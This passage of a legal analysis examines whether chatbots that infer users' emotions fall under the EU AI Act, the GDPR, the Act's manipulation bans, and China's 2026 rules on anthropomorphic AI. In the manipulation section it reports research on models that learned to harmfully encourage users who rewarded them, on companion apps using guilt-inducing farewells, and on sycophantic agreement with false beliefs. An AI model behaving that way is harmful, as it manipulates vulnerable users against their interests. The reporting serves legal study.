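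The newest guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), add almost nothing on this question. They concern Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties. The Commission published a draft on 8 May 2026 and approved the content on 20 July, when it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Its web page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. That fits reports of formal adoption on 5 November, but the only publication date on the page is 20 July.

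The text approved in July repeats the definition of emotion recognition in Article 3(39) and refers readers to the guidelines on high-risk systems. The fullest official explanation of the term is therefore in those guidelines, which the Commission published as a draft for consultation.

### Can an accidental inference be a purpose?

Speech, unlike text, can supply biometric data. For a chatbot that listens, most of the argument is about the words "for the purpose of" in the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

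Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation. Suppose a provider describes its voice assistant as a tool for answering questions. It can argue that inferring emotions isn't a use of the product at all. The inference is a by-product of training, which nobody asked for and which the provider may never have looked for. The European Commission gives this argument some support in its draft, where a system can't be high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, if its intended purpose doesn't include one of those uses. (There are two exceptions, neither of which concerns emotions.)

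The opposite view would also have strange results. Any model that processes speech well probably picks up something about the speaker's mood, since tone helps show what a person means. If that were enough to make a system an emotion recognition system, ordinary dictation software might be one, and employers might be breaking the law by giving it to their staff.

But inferring emotions can be one of a system's purposes without being its final aim. In another of the draft's examples, a call centre analyses customers' voices so that it can pass angry callers to a human agent. The European Commission counts this system as emotion recognition, even though the call centre infers emotions only to provide good service. A company that designs its assistant to adapt to a user's tone can't avoid the definition by saying that it only wants to give better answers.

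The draft's chapter on general principles creates a further difficulty for general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This rule could easily apply to a voice assistant whose customers might play it recordings and ask which callers sound angry. It is harder to apply to a representation that no customer uses, because that isn't a use of the system.

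The February 2025 guidelines can support either side. In a footnote, the European Commission extends the phrase "AI systems to infer emotions" to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a provider places it on the market. A voice model could meet that test just because its activations contain the information. But the Commission also discusses security systems that look for aggressive behaviour in a football crowd and inevitably screen stadium staff too. The workplace ban doesn't cover these systems because their primary objective isn't to assess employees' emotions, although deployers must use safeguards.

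The stadium example gives limited support to a provider who argues that incidental inferences don't count, because the stadium system can be designed to recognize emotions, and only its inferences about staff are incidental. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions as a secondary function. Its example is a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions, which is closer to a voice assistant than the stadium system is.

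If a model merely represents a user's emotions in its activations, inferring emotions probably isn't one of the system's purposes. It becomes one if the provider designs the product to use the representation, advertises that the product responds to people's feelings, or gives someone a way to read the representation. A provider that trained its voice model to sound comforting whenever a user sounded upset would have made the inference part of the design, even if no document mentioned emotion.

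The case is harder when a provider knows that its models might represent users' emotions, and after the research on emotion vectors, a large provider can't easily claim not to know. But the Act defines purpose by what the provider intends, and a provider can know about a side effect without intending it.

### What follows if a system qualifies

Three sets of rules apply to emotion recognition systems, and they start on different dates. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the omnibus, postponed the last set, the high-risk requirements, shortly before they were due to begin.

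| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education, Article 5(1)(f) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice to the people exposed, Article 50(3) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, Annex III, point 1(c) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data, so its wording alone could cover text. But the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. The article doesn't mention intentions either. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering them, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may not.

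The ban exists because employers have power over workers, and schools over students. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment, probation and remote work, and "education" to include admissions and online courses. This ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The call centre may still use emotion recognition to train staff if the results don't reach human resources or affect anyone's job.

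The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Therapeutic use means use of a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. Employers might be allowed to measure stress where a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, such as when staff handle hazardous chemicals, but they couldn't use the readings to assess performance.

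Outside these two settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk, so providers will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Inferring an individual's emotions would often be profiling.

Under the European Parliament and Council's omnibus, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A voice companion launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, although a provider that replaced the underlying model would have to argue that this wasn't a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

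The duty to give notice already applies. Deployers must notify everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. Article 50(3) doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is operating, and it doesn't entitle people to see what the system inferred about them.

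It may also be unclear who has to give the notice when someone talks to a voice assistant at home, because a person using a system for private purposes isn't a deployer. The European Commission says one company can be both provider and deployer, and that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it's used. A company that runs its own assistant as a service probably fits that description, but the Commission's guidelines give no such example for emotion recognition.

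### Six products

The table applies the definition to six products. Biometric data and purpose come apart in several of them.

| Product | Biometric data? | Is inferring emotion a purpose? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chatbot | No | Usually not | Not covered |
| Voice assistant that processes audio directly | Yes | Depends on design and marketing | Uncertain |
| Voice assistant that transcribes speech first | Not if only the words remain | Usually not | Usually not covered |
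| Tutor with a camera | Yes | Yes, if it adapts to frustration or boredom | Banned in schools, high-risk elsewhere |
| HR tool that scores emails | No | Yes | Not covered |
| Text chatbot with an added emotion probe | No | Yes | Not covered |

The typed chatbot is the easiest case, because without biometric data the definition doesn't apply. This holds even if the model represents the user's desperation in great detail and its owner advertises that it understands feelings. The same is true of the lender's chatbot, so any legal obstacle to it has to come from other rules, such as the GDPR or the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation.

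When a voice assistant processes audio directly, the model receives the sound of the user's voice, including its pitch, pace and tremor. This probably makes the activations biometric data, and whether the assistant is an emotion recognition system then depends on its purpose. It likely is one if the provider promotes it as responsive to mood, but there's a good argument that it isn't if the provider offers it as a search tool and has done nothing to make it respond to tone.

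Someone who says "I've just got an eviction notice" in a shaky voice reveals distress through both the words and the voice, but only an inference from the voice is biometric. An emotion probe on an audio model might rely entirely on the words. To find out, a researcher could record the same sentence in a calm voice and a shaky one and see whether the probe's reading changes. This is the same issue as the text-only floor, but here the result could affect which law applies.

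If the assistant transcribes speech first, the language model receives only words, and any emotion it infers comes from text. That inference isn't biometric just because the words were spoken, since the rule can't be meant to treat a dictated message differently from an identical typed one. The answer changes if the transcript includes cues like "[sobbing]" or "[raised voice]". Detecting a raised voice isn't emotion recognition by itself, but if the provider intends the chatbot to infer anger from it, the rule would probably cover both the transcription system and the chatbot, because the European Commission assesses connected systems as a whole.

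Transcribing first therefore has a legal advantage as well as a privacy advantage. *The Model Hears You* (2025), a position paper on audio language models, recommends the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the information it needs for its task. An assistant that sets timers would need only the words. But an assistant that receives only the words can't respond to a user's crying.

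The ban applies most clearly to the tutor with a camera. If a school requires students to use it and it infers from their faces that they are bored or frustrated, the school is breaking the law. The European Commission also treats inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited, so calling the feature "engagement tracking" wouldn't make it legal. If an adult chooses the same tutor to learn a language at home, the ban doesn't apply, but the tutor is a high-risk system. If the tutor uses its camera only to read handwritten homework and happens to capture the student's face, it is again uncertain whether inferring emotions is part of the system's purpose.

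On the Commission's interpretation, the ban doesn't cover the HR tool because it analyzes only emails, even though its whole purpose is to score how employees feel at work, where the Act is strictest. If the tool also measured typing rhythm, it would be illegal. It may still be high-risk because Annex III separately covers systems for recruiting people and managing them at work. EU countries can also adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

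For the last product, suppose a developer trains a probe to detect sadness in a text chatbot's activations and shows the result to support staff. The inference is now intentional, so the argument about purpose no longer applies. The system still falls outside the definition because it uses only text. If the developer added the same probe to an audio model, the system could meet both conditions. The developer could then take on the legal duties of a provider, which, under the European Commission's draft, apply to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

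### What earlier drafts covered

The European Commission's 2021 proposal already defined emotion recognition by reference to biometric data, but it was much more lenient than the final Act. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, objected that it treated most emotion recognition as low or minimal risk and required little more than telling people about it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the proposal had no workplace ban.

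In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that went much further. Its definition covered the "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions" of groups as well as individuals. It also added a category called "biometric-based data" for physical, physiological or behavioural signals, whether or not they could identify a person. This closed a gap in the Commission's proposal, which had used the GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data and so might not have covered a system that read anger in an anonymous voice.

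Neither phrase is in the final Act. The definition went back to "emotions or intentions". Lawmakers also dropped "biometric-based data", but they removed the identification requirement from the definition of biometric data, so the final text includes much of what Parliament wanted the extra category to cover.

"States of mind" would have made it easier to include states like confusion or concentration, which aren't obviously emotions. It wouldn't have brought in typed text, since it described what a system infers and not the data it uses. "Behavioural signals" might have covered text on a generous reading, but Parliament's examples were bodily ones, such as pulse, voice, gait and keystrokes. The drafting history is therefore poor support for reading text into the final definition, because lawmakers dropped the broader wording, and even that probably didn't cover text.

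### Should the law cover text?

The argument for covering text is that an employer who scores workers' morale makes the same inference, and can do the same harm, whether the score comes from a webcam or from emails. The current rule also gives employers a reason to switch to emails, which are already cheaper to analyse.

The scientific doubts in Recital 44 also apply to text, at least in part. According to the recital, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the resulting errors may be discriminatory. Lv and colleagues found that models are bad at recognising hidden emotions in text, and Okawa and colleagues found that a model's mistakes about emotion followed stereotypes of race, religion and disability.

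A common argument for leaving text out of the Act's definition of emotion recognition is that people choose their words but have less control over their faces and voices. This is partly right, since a person can avoid mentioning an eviction notice in a message more easily than they can keep their voice steady. But people also reveal things in writing without meaning to, and few know what a model can infer from a handful of ordinary sentences.

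A more serious objection is that such a rule would be too broad. If text counted as biometric data and purpose were defined loosely, nearly every chatbot would be an emotion recognition system. Companies couldn't let their employees use one, and schools would have to remove them from classrooms. Ordinary software that sorts customer complaints by tone would become high-risk. A provider might respond by making its chatbot ignore distress.

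That is a good reason not to extend the present definition to text, but it doesn't justify leaving out the HR tool that scores emails. A narrower rule could cover text only where someone designs or uses a system to score, record or report the emotions of identifiable workers or students. It would apply to the HR tool, and to a chatbot with an emotion probe if an employer used the probe on its staff. It wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that answers a sad message kindly.

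Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to change the definition or the ban. In the 2026 omnibus, the European Parliament and Council amended Article 5 to also prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The list of high-risk uses is easier to change. According to the European Commission's draft, the Commission must review the list every year and can extend it by itself under certain conditions.

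## What do data protection law and the EU ban on manipulative AI add?

Typed messages fall outside the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, but other EU rules still apply to them. The GDPR covers what a company does with information about identifiable people, including guesses about how they feel. Two other bans in the AI Act cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, whatever kind of data the system receives. None of these rules forbids a model from merely representing a user's mood.

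### Is an inferred emotion personal data?

The GDPR treats information about a person as personal data if someone knows, or could work out, who that person is. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interprets this very broadly. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the court decided that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments count as well as facts, as long as their "content, purpose or effect" links them to a particular person. (The case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition is essentially the same.)

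A note that a user "seems desperate" is an assessment of the same kind, and it doesn't seem to matter that software made it. The note relates to the user because its content is about them. If the content were unclear, the way a company used the note could also make it relate to the user. Korff (2014) quotes a similar test from the EU's former data protection working party, under which data relate to a person if someone uses them "to determine or influence the way in which that person is treated or evaluated". An inferred mood is information about the user even if nothing depends on it, so the lack of an experiment on whether a represented emotion changes the reply matters less here.

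The best authority for the view that activations aren't personal data is a case about people applying to live in the Netherlands. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data*, the CJEU ruled that the legal analysis in an internal document was not personal data. A provider could compare its model's activations to that document, since both are working steps that outsiders weren't meant to see. But the officials were analysing how the law applied to an applicant, while "desperate" describes the person. The examiner's comments on Nowak's script were also internal, and they were still his personal data.

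The person must also be identifiable, and whether they are can differ from one company to another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the details that showed who had written them. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as *EDPS v SRB*, confirmed that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Whether they are depends on whether the holder could realistically identify the people.

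Suppose a wellbeing app sends its users' messages to a model provider under random codes instead of names. The messages are personal data for the app, which knows who wrote them. They might not be personal data for the provider, although people tend to mention their names, employers and towns, which could identify them. This uncertainty doesn't excuse the app from telling users where their messages go, because in the SRB case the CJEU judged the duty to inform people from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time it collected them.

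*EDPS v SRB* also makes it easier to show that a user's own words are personal data. The court held that personal opinions are so closely linked to their authors that a regulator doesn't have to examine their content, purpose or effect. This holding doesn't cover a mood that the model infers, because the user never expressed it as an opinion, so *Nowak* is the better authority for inferred moods.

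*EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements according to the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it. The GDPR doesn't apply if nobody can identify those people. Emotions inferred by a chatbot with user accounts and saved conversations are much easier to link to a particular person.

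### Activations that nobody reads

Under the GDPR, "processing" means almost any operation on personal data, including use, however brief. A chatbot therefore processes personal data as soon as it runs the eviction message through its layers, because the message is about an identifiable person. It is uncertain whether the representation of desperation is also personal data, to which the user would have separate rights.

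The closest guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The opinion considers whether a trained model can contain personal data about people in its training set. The Board said that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the link, and that the information may be inaccurate because it is only a statistical inference. The test is whether someone could extract the information with means they are reasonably likely to use.

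The Board was discussing a model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, and not its activations. Its reasoning carries over quite well, though, because a probe is software that extracts encoded information about a person. A provider that has built a probe for distress has the means to extract that information, but a company that rents the model and sees only its replies does not. A provider that could build a probe but hasn't falls between these two cases, and the published research on emotion vectors makes it harder for that provider to argue that extraction is unrealistic.

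There is a good argument against going this far. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, warned that official guidance and the CJEU's case law could soon make nearly all information personal data. If users had separate rights over each of the two million activation values behind a reply, they would also need rights over each value in a spellchecker's working memory. It seems more sensible to treat unread activations as part of processing the message, and to ask whether that processing as a whole is lawful and fair.

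None of these authorities deals with activations, so that is a prediction rather than settled law. The EDPB's opinion also leaves out special-category data, profiling and impact assessments, the topics that matter most for emotions. It does rule out the defence that a model is anonymous, in the sense that nobody can extract its training data, because the GDPR still applies to the personal data that a company collects when people use the model.

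### When does a mood become health data?

The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, including data about mental health, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Emotions aren't listed as a special category. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that emotion data are never special-category data as such, whether a system infers them from text, a face or a voice. On their view, sadness inferred from a heart-rate reading isn't health data, even though the reading itself is.

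That seems right for "annoyed today", which isn't about health, but it is too sweeping for "probably depressed". Depression is a medical condition, and a note with "probably" in it is still a claim about the user's mental health, though a less certain one.

The CJEU's judgment in case C-184/20 supports this distinction. VBB's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the case concerned declarations, published online, that named the declarant's partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it, so publishing it counted as processing special-category data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the wider rule, which covers personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including information about health.

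It is less clear how far this rule extends to weak clues. The name of someone's partner usually reveals their sexual orientation, but a gloomy message is poor evidence of depression. If every weak clue counted, a message saying "tired again" would be health data, and processing almost any conversation would need special justification.

Desperation is a normal reaction to losing a home, so a single reading of it from the eviction message probably isn't health data. But a company that stored such readings for a month might hold health data, even if no single reading qualified, because doctors diagnose depression partly by how long a low mood lasts.

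How the law classifies an inferred mood may not matter much to a company that keeps transcripts. A user who mentions taking antidepressants has supplied health data directly. The EDPB points to the CJEU's 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, under which one sensitive item brings a whole set of data under the prohibition if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them. Chat messages fit this description well, since no one can know in advance what a user will type.

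The classification does matter for a company that keeps only mood scores, and for advertising. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling that uses special-category data. The ban would stop a covered platform from targeting ads at users it had scored as "probably depressed", but not at adults it had scored as "annoyed today".

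### What changes when someone logs the inference

If the developer of the text chatbot with an added emotion probe starts saving the probe's readings, the company's duties become much more concrete, even though the model's computations stay the same.

| | Activation, discarded after the reply | Probe score, saved to an account |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Probably the same as for answering the message | Needs a purpose and justification of its own |
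| Notice to the user | Covered by a description of how the chatbot processes messages | Purpose of the inference, and the category of data |
| Access | Nothing left to hand over | A copy of the score |
| Rectification | Nothing left to correct | The user can dispute the score |
| Erasure | Happens anyway | On request in some cases, or when the company no longer needs the score |

Many companies would rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. Under the EDPB's three-part test, the company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and must show that the user's interests don't outweigh it. The last part depends partly on what users can reasonably expect.

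A chatbot that takes the tone of the eviction message into account when answering should pass. The user sent the message to get an answer, and a system can't interpret it properly if it ignores the tone. A lender that saves a desperation score to decide when to offer a loan would probably fail, because few users would expect this use and it works against them.

If the score is health data, the company needs more than legitimate interests. It also needs one of the exceptions for special-category data, most realistically explicit consent. The exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves doesn't apply, because it requires an intention to make the information available to the general public, which someone confiding in a chatbot doesn't have.

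Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that the usual transparency duty, to inform people when collecting their data, doesn't apply to inferred emotions because the user never provided them. Official guidance does require a company to explain the purpose of an inference and the category of data it produces. A company could therefore write "we infer your emotional state to improve our support" in its privacy notice without telling a particular user that it had labelled them "desperate", which Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga call a loophole.

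Users can narrow the loophole by exercising their right of access. *Nowak* gave an exam candidate access to an examiner's comments, and by the same logic a user should be able to get a saved score. The provider doesn't have to keep activations just to answer later requests. If it saved the transcript, it could recompute them, but requiring that would be odd. The provider would have to create a new inference about the user's feelings just to disclose it, and the user would learn nothing from a file of two million numbers.

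In *Nowak*, the CJEU pointed out that exam candidates can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers afterwards, because a faithful record of a wrong answer is accurate. The record would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts. The same reasoning applies to a probe's score. If a probe scored a relieved user's message 0.91 for desperation, a record of that score may be accurate, but a record that the user is desperate would be false.

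How the company uses the score determines which of the two it has recorded. If staff treat 0.91 as a fact about the customer, the customer has a good case for having it corrected or deleted. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga make the related point that the GDPR's standard of accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A rough score might be accurate enough for counting unhappy-sounding messages each week, but far too inaccurate for deciding how to treat one person.

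Saving scores for each user would usually count as profiling as well. Profiling alone doesn't give users a right to refuse. But the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a bank would need a specific justification to automatically refuse credit because of an inferred mood, while a chatbot wouldn't need one to use gentler wording.

### Action against companion apps

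The best-known European case concerns Replika, a companion chatbot from the US company Luka. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly out of concern that an app designed to affect people's mood could be risky for children and emotionally fragile users. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, finding that it had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no effective way of checking users' ages.

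Because these are ordinary GDPR violations, the case is good evidence that a regulator can act against a text-based companion without examining its activations, but it does little to settle the legal status of an inferred mood.

Saved conversations can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.ai, another companion platform, filed for bankruptcy protection in the US in October 2026. Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that someone may now buy or license its vast collection of sensitive conversations, some of them with very young users. A buyer could run old transcripts through a newer model and infer moods that nobody had looked for at the time. Where the GDPR applied, the buyer would need a legal basis for this, regardless of what users agreed to when they wrote the messages.

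### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules, and as of early December 2026 it isn't law.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the amendment would have meant that data aren't necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. A model provider that receives messages under random codes would have had a clearer argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. But the member states' governments rejected the change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation.

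Another part of their position could matter more for inferred emotions. A new Article 88bis would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when processing personal data "in the context of AI". The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make such processing automatically lawful. The text mentions people's right to object and companies' duty to take protective measures, but noyb dismisses both because they already apply.

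noyb is campaigning against the proposal, and its reading may turn out to be too pessimistic. If it is right, a company that logs moods with an AI system could find it much easier to justify doing so. Health data would presumably still need an exception of their own.

The European Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the governments. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in October that its political camps were still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Workers may have the most to lose. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, Turki reported in November (netzpolitik.org, listed under *Digitaler Omnibus*). Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. If an HR tool scores employees' emails for morale, such a request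 may be their only way to see the scores, because the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover text.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the European Commission's guidelines by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system breaks one of these bans only if it meets all of that ban's conditions.

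| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behaviour | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts the person's behaviour |
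| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

None of these conditions refers to biometric data or any other kind of input. The bans concern what a system does to people, so they can apply whether a lender's chatbot detects desperation from a trembling voice, from typed words, or not at all. For the same reason, they do not cover a chatbot that represents a user's distress in detail and then gives sensible advice.

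Several of the guidelines' examples are systems that could do damage through words alone: chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves or others, an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges, and systems that target older people with deceptive offers.

The case against the lender's chatbot under the manipulation ban is fairly strong. If the loan isn't really "available only tonight", the offer is deceptive. It pushes the writer to decide before comparing alternatives, which could well impair their ability to make an informed decision. Recital 29 of the Act counts serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as significant harm, and an expensive loan could easily have such effects on someone who has been unemployed for 18 months. If the offer does expire at midnight, the lender has a better defence, because the deadline isn't deceptive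 and the regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative in some other way.

The exploitation ban doesn't require proof of deception, but the user must be vulnerable for one of the listed reasons, and emotion isn't one of them. The writer facing eviction probably qualifies because of their economic situation. A well-paid professional who is desperate after a divorce probably doesn't, even if the chatbot detects the desperation just as reliably and exploits it in the same way. Long-term depression might qualify as a disability, but a bad day would not. The professional would have to rely on the manipulation ban, which doesn't require a listed vulnerability.

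### Does anyone have to intend it?

Both bans apply if a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. Recital 29 adds that the provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm.

The word "purposefully" makes the manipulation ban harder to apply to a chatbot that learned to manipulate without being told to. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on user feedback learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it, although nobody had told it to look for them. A provider could argue that nobody used the technique purposefully because nobody chose it. A regulator could answer that the model's behaviour was systematic and served the goal of its training, and that the word "effect" in the ban would achieve little if every learned technique were exempt. The regulator's reading fits the aim of the ban better,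 but the wording leaves room for doubt.

The exploitation ban avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". But it would cover only some of the users whom that model targeted, because gullibility counts as a vulnerability only if it results from something like age or disability.

According to Recital 29, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer can't control. So a chatbot shouldn't become illegal just because one user misreads an ordinary answer and makes a terrible decision.

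### What a regulator would have to prove

The evidence on manipulation seldom covers all the conditions. In the study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt-inducing farewells made people stay much longer. That is decent evidence of a manipulative technique and changed behaviour, but not of significant harm, since a longer chat may take up only half an hour. The finding that warm models agreed with users' false beliefs is also weak evidence of significant harm, because the harm depends on the belief. Agreeing that the Earth is flat does little damage, but agreeing with a false belief about chest pain could be fatal.

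Less serious manipulation may still break the GDPR, which requires companies to process personal data fairly, whether or not anyone proves significant harm. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that using data about someone's emotions to manipulate them can violate this requirement. They also worried that the AI Act, then a draft, would ignore economic loss and wasted time. The final Act does cover serious financial harm, but probably not wasted time alone.

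A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model inferred an emotion, though a record of the inference would help. If the lender's logs showed that the loan offer appeared whenever a desperation score passed 0.8, the lender could hardly call the timing a coincidence. Without such a record, the regulator could test the chatbot from outside. It could send hundreds of pairs of messages, one calm and one desperate, that describe the same debts and eviction date, and count how often the chatbot makes the offer in response to each kind. If the desperate messages drew the offer far more often, the regulator would have good evidence that the chatbot targets desperation, even without access to the model's activations. It would still have to prove that the offers distort borrowers' decisions and are likely to do them significant harm.

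## Which laws require a chatbot to notice distress?

China requires companies that offer emotionally engaging chatbots to respond when a user shows extreme emotions, which is hard to do without inferring emotions. Laws in twelve US states require less, mostly that a company detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. These laws apply to typed conversations, so they can require companies to infer emotions from text, which the EU's emotion recognition rules don't cover.

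### China's rules on emotional interaction

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains a full Japanese translation. Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

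In most cases, whether the Measures apply therefore depends on the word "continuing". In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the Measures cover long-term companionship but not a one-off chat with a customer service bot. A homework helper is harder to classify if a lonely student confides in it every evening. The exclusion for education might not protect its provider, and the Measures don't specify how much confiding would bring the service within their scope.

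Article 13 contains the duty to notice distress, which changed a good deal after the draft of December 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened public consultation on that draft with its notice *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which includes the draft text.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Be able to recognise the user's state, and assess the user's emotions and dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
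| Extreme emotions | Take necessary measures to intervene | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Danger to life | If the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, a person takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | If the user clearly shows a state that threatens life or health, the provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
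| Danger to property | Offer comfort and professional help, and notify the emergency contact of an older user | For a major loss, the same response as for danger to life |
| Who must name a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older people | Every user |

The final text no longer requires providers to assess every user's emotions, but three of its provisions make it a poor strategy never to look for distress. Providers must promptly identify risks to users, and they must be able to warn users about excessive dependence. They must also carry out a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment has to cover how they identify users in extreme emotional states, so a provider with no means of noticing distress would have nothing to report there. Without these provisions, the rule on extreme emotions might favour a provider that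 never looks, because it applies only when the provider finds that a user is in such a state.

So the change probably affects what providers infer less than what they do next. A human no longer has to take over, which matters a lot for a service with millions of users. But the provider must now contact somebody over a major financial loss as well as a threat to life, whatever the user's age.

The triggers are hard to apply to the eviction message. Its single sentence about unemployment and an eviction notice describes a desperate situation but doesn't obviously express an extreme emotion. It's also unclear whether losing a rented home is a "major property loss". If it is, the provider would have to contact the writer's emergency contact, perhaps a parent who doesn't know about the eviction.

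When a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must show a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use, which only requires measuring how long the user has been using the service.

The Measures don't specify how to detect distress or dependence. Based on the draft, SESEC, a European standards office in China, expected that national standards would have to set the thresholds. Those standards apparently hadn't been issued when the Measures took effect, since a Chinese standards official called for more work on them in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises how the Measures define vulnerable groups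 and proposes taking users' mental condition into account. That would protect a depressed 30-year-old, whom the special rules for minors and older people don't cover, but the provider would first have to identify which users are depressed.

The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or for committing a serious one. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service, and app stores must check the service's safety assessment before listing it, so losing access to users is a bigger threat to a large company than the fine.

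### California and New York

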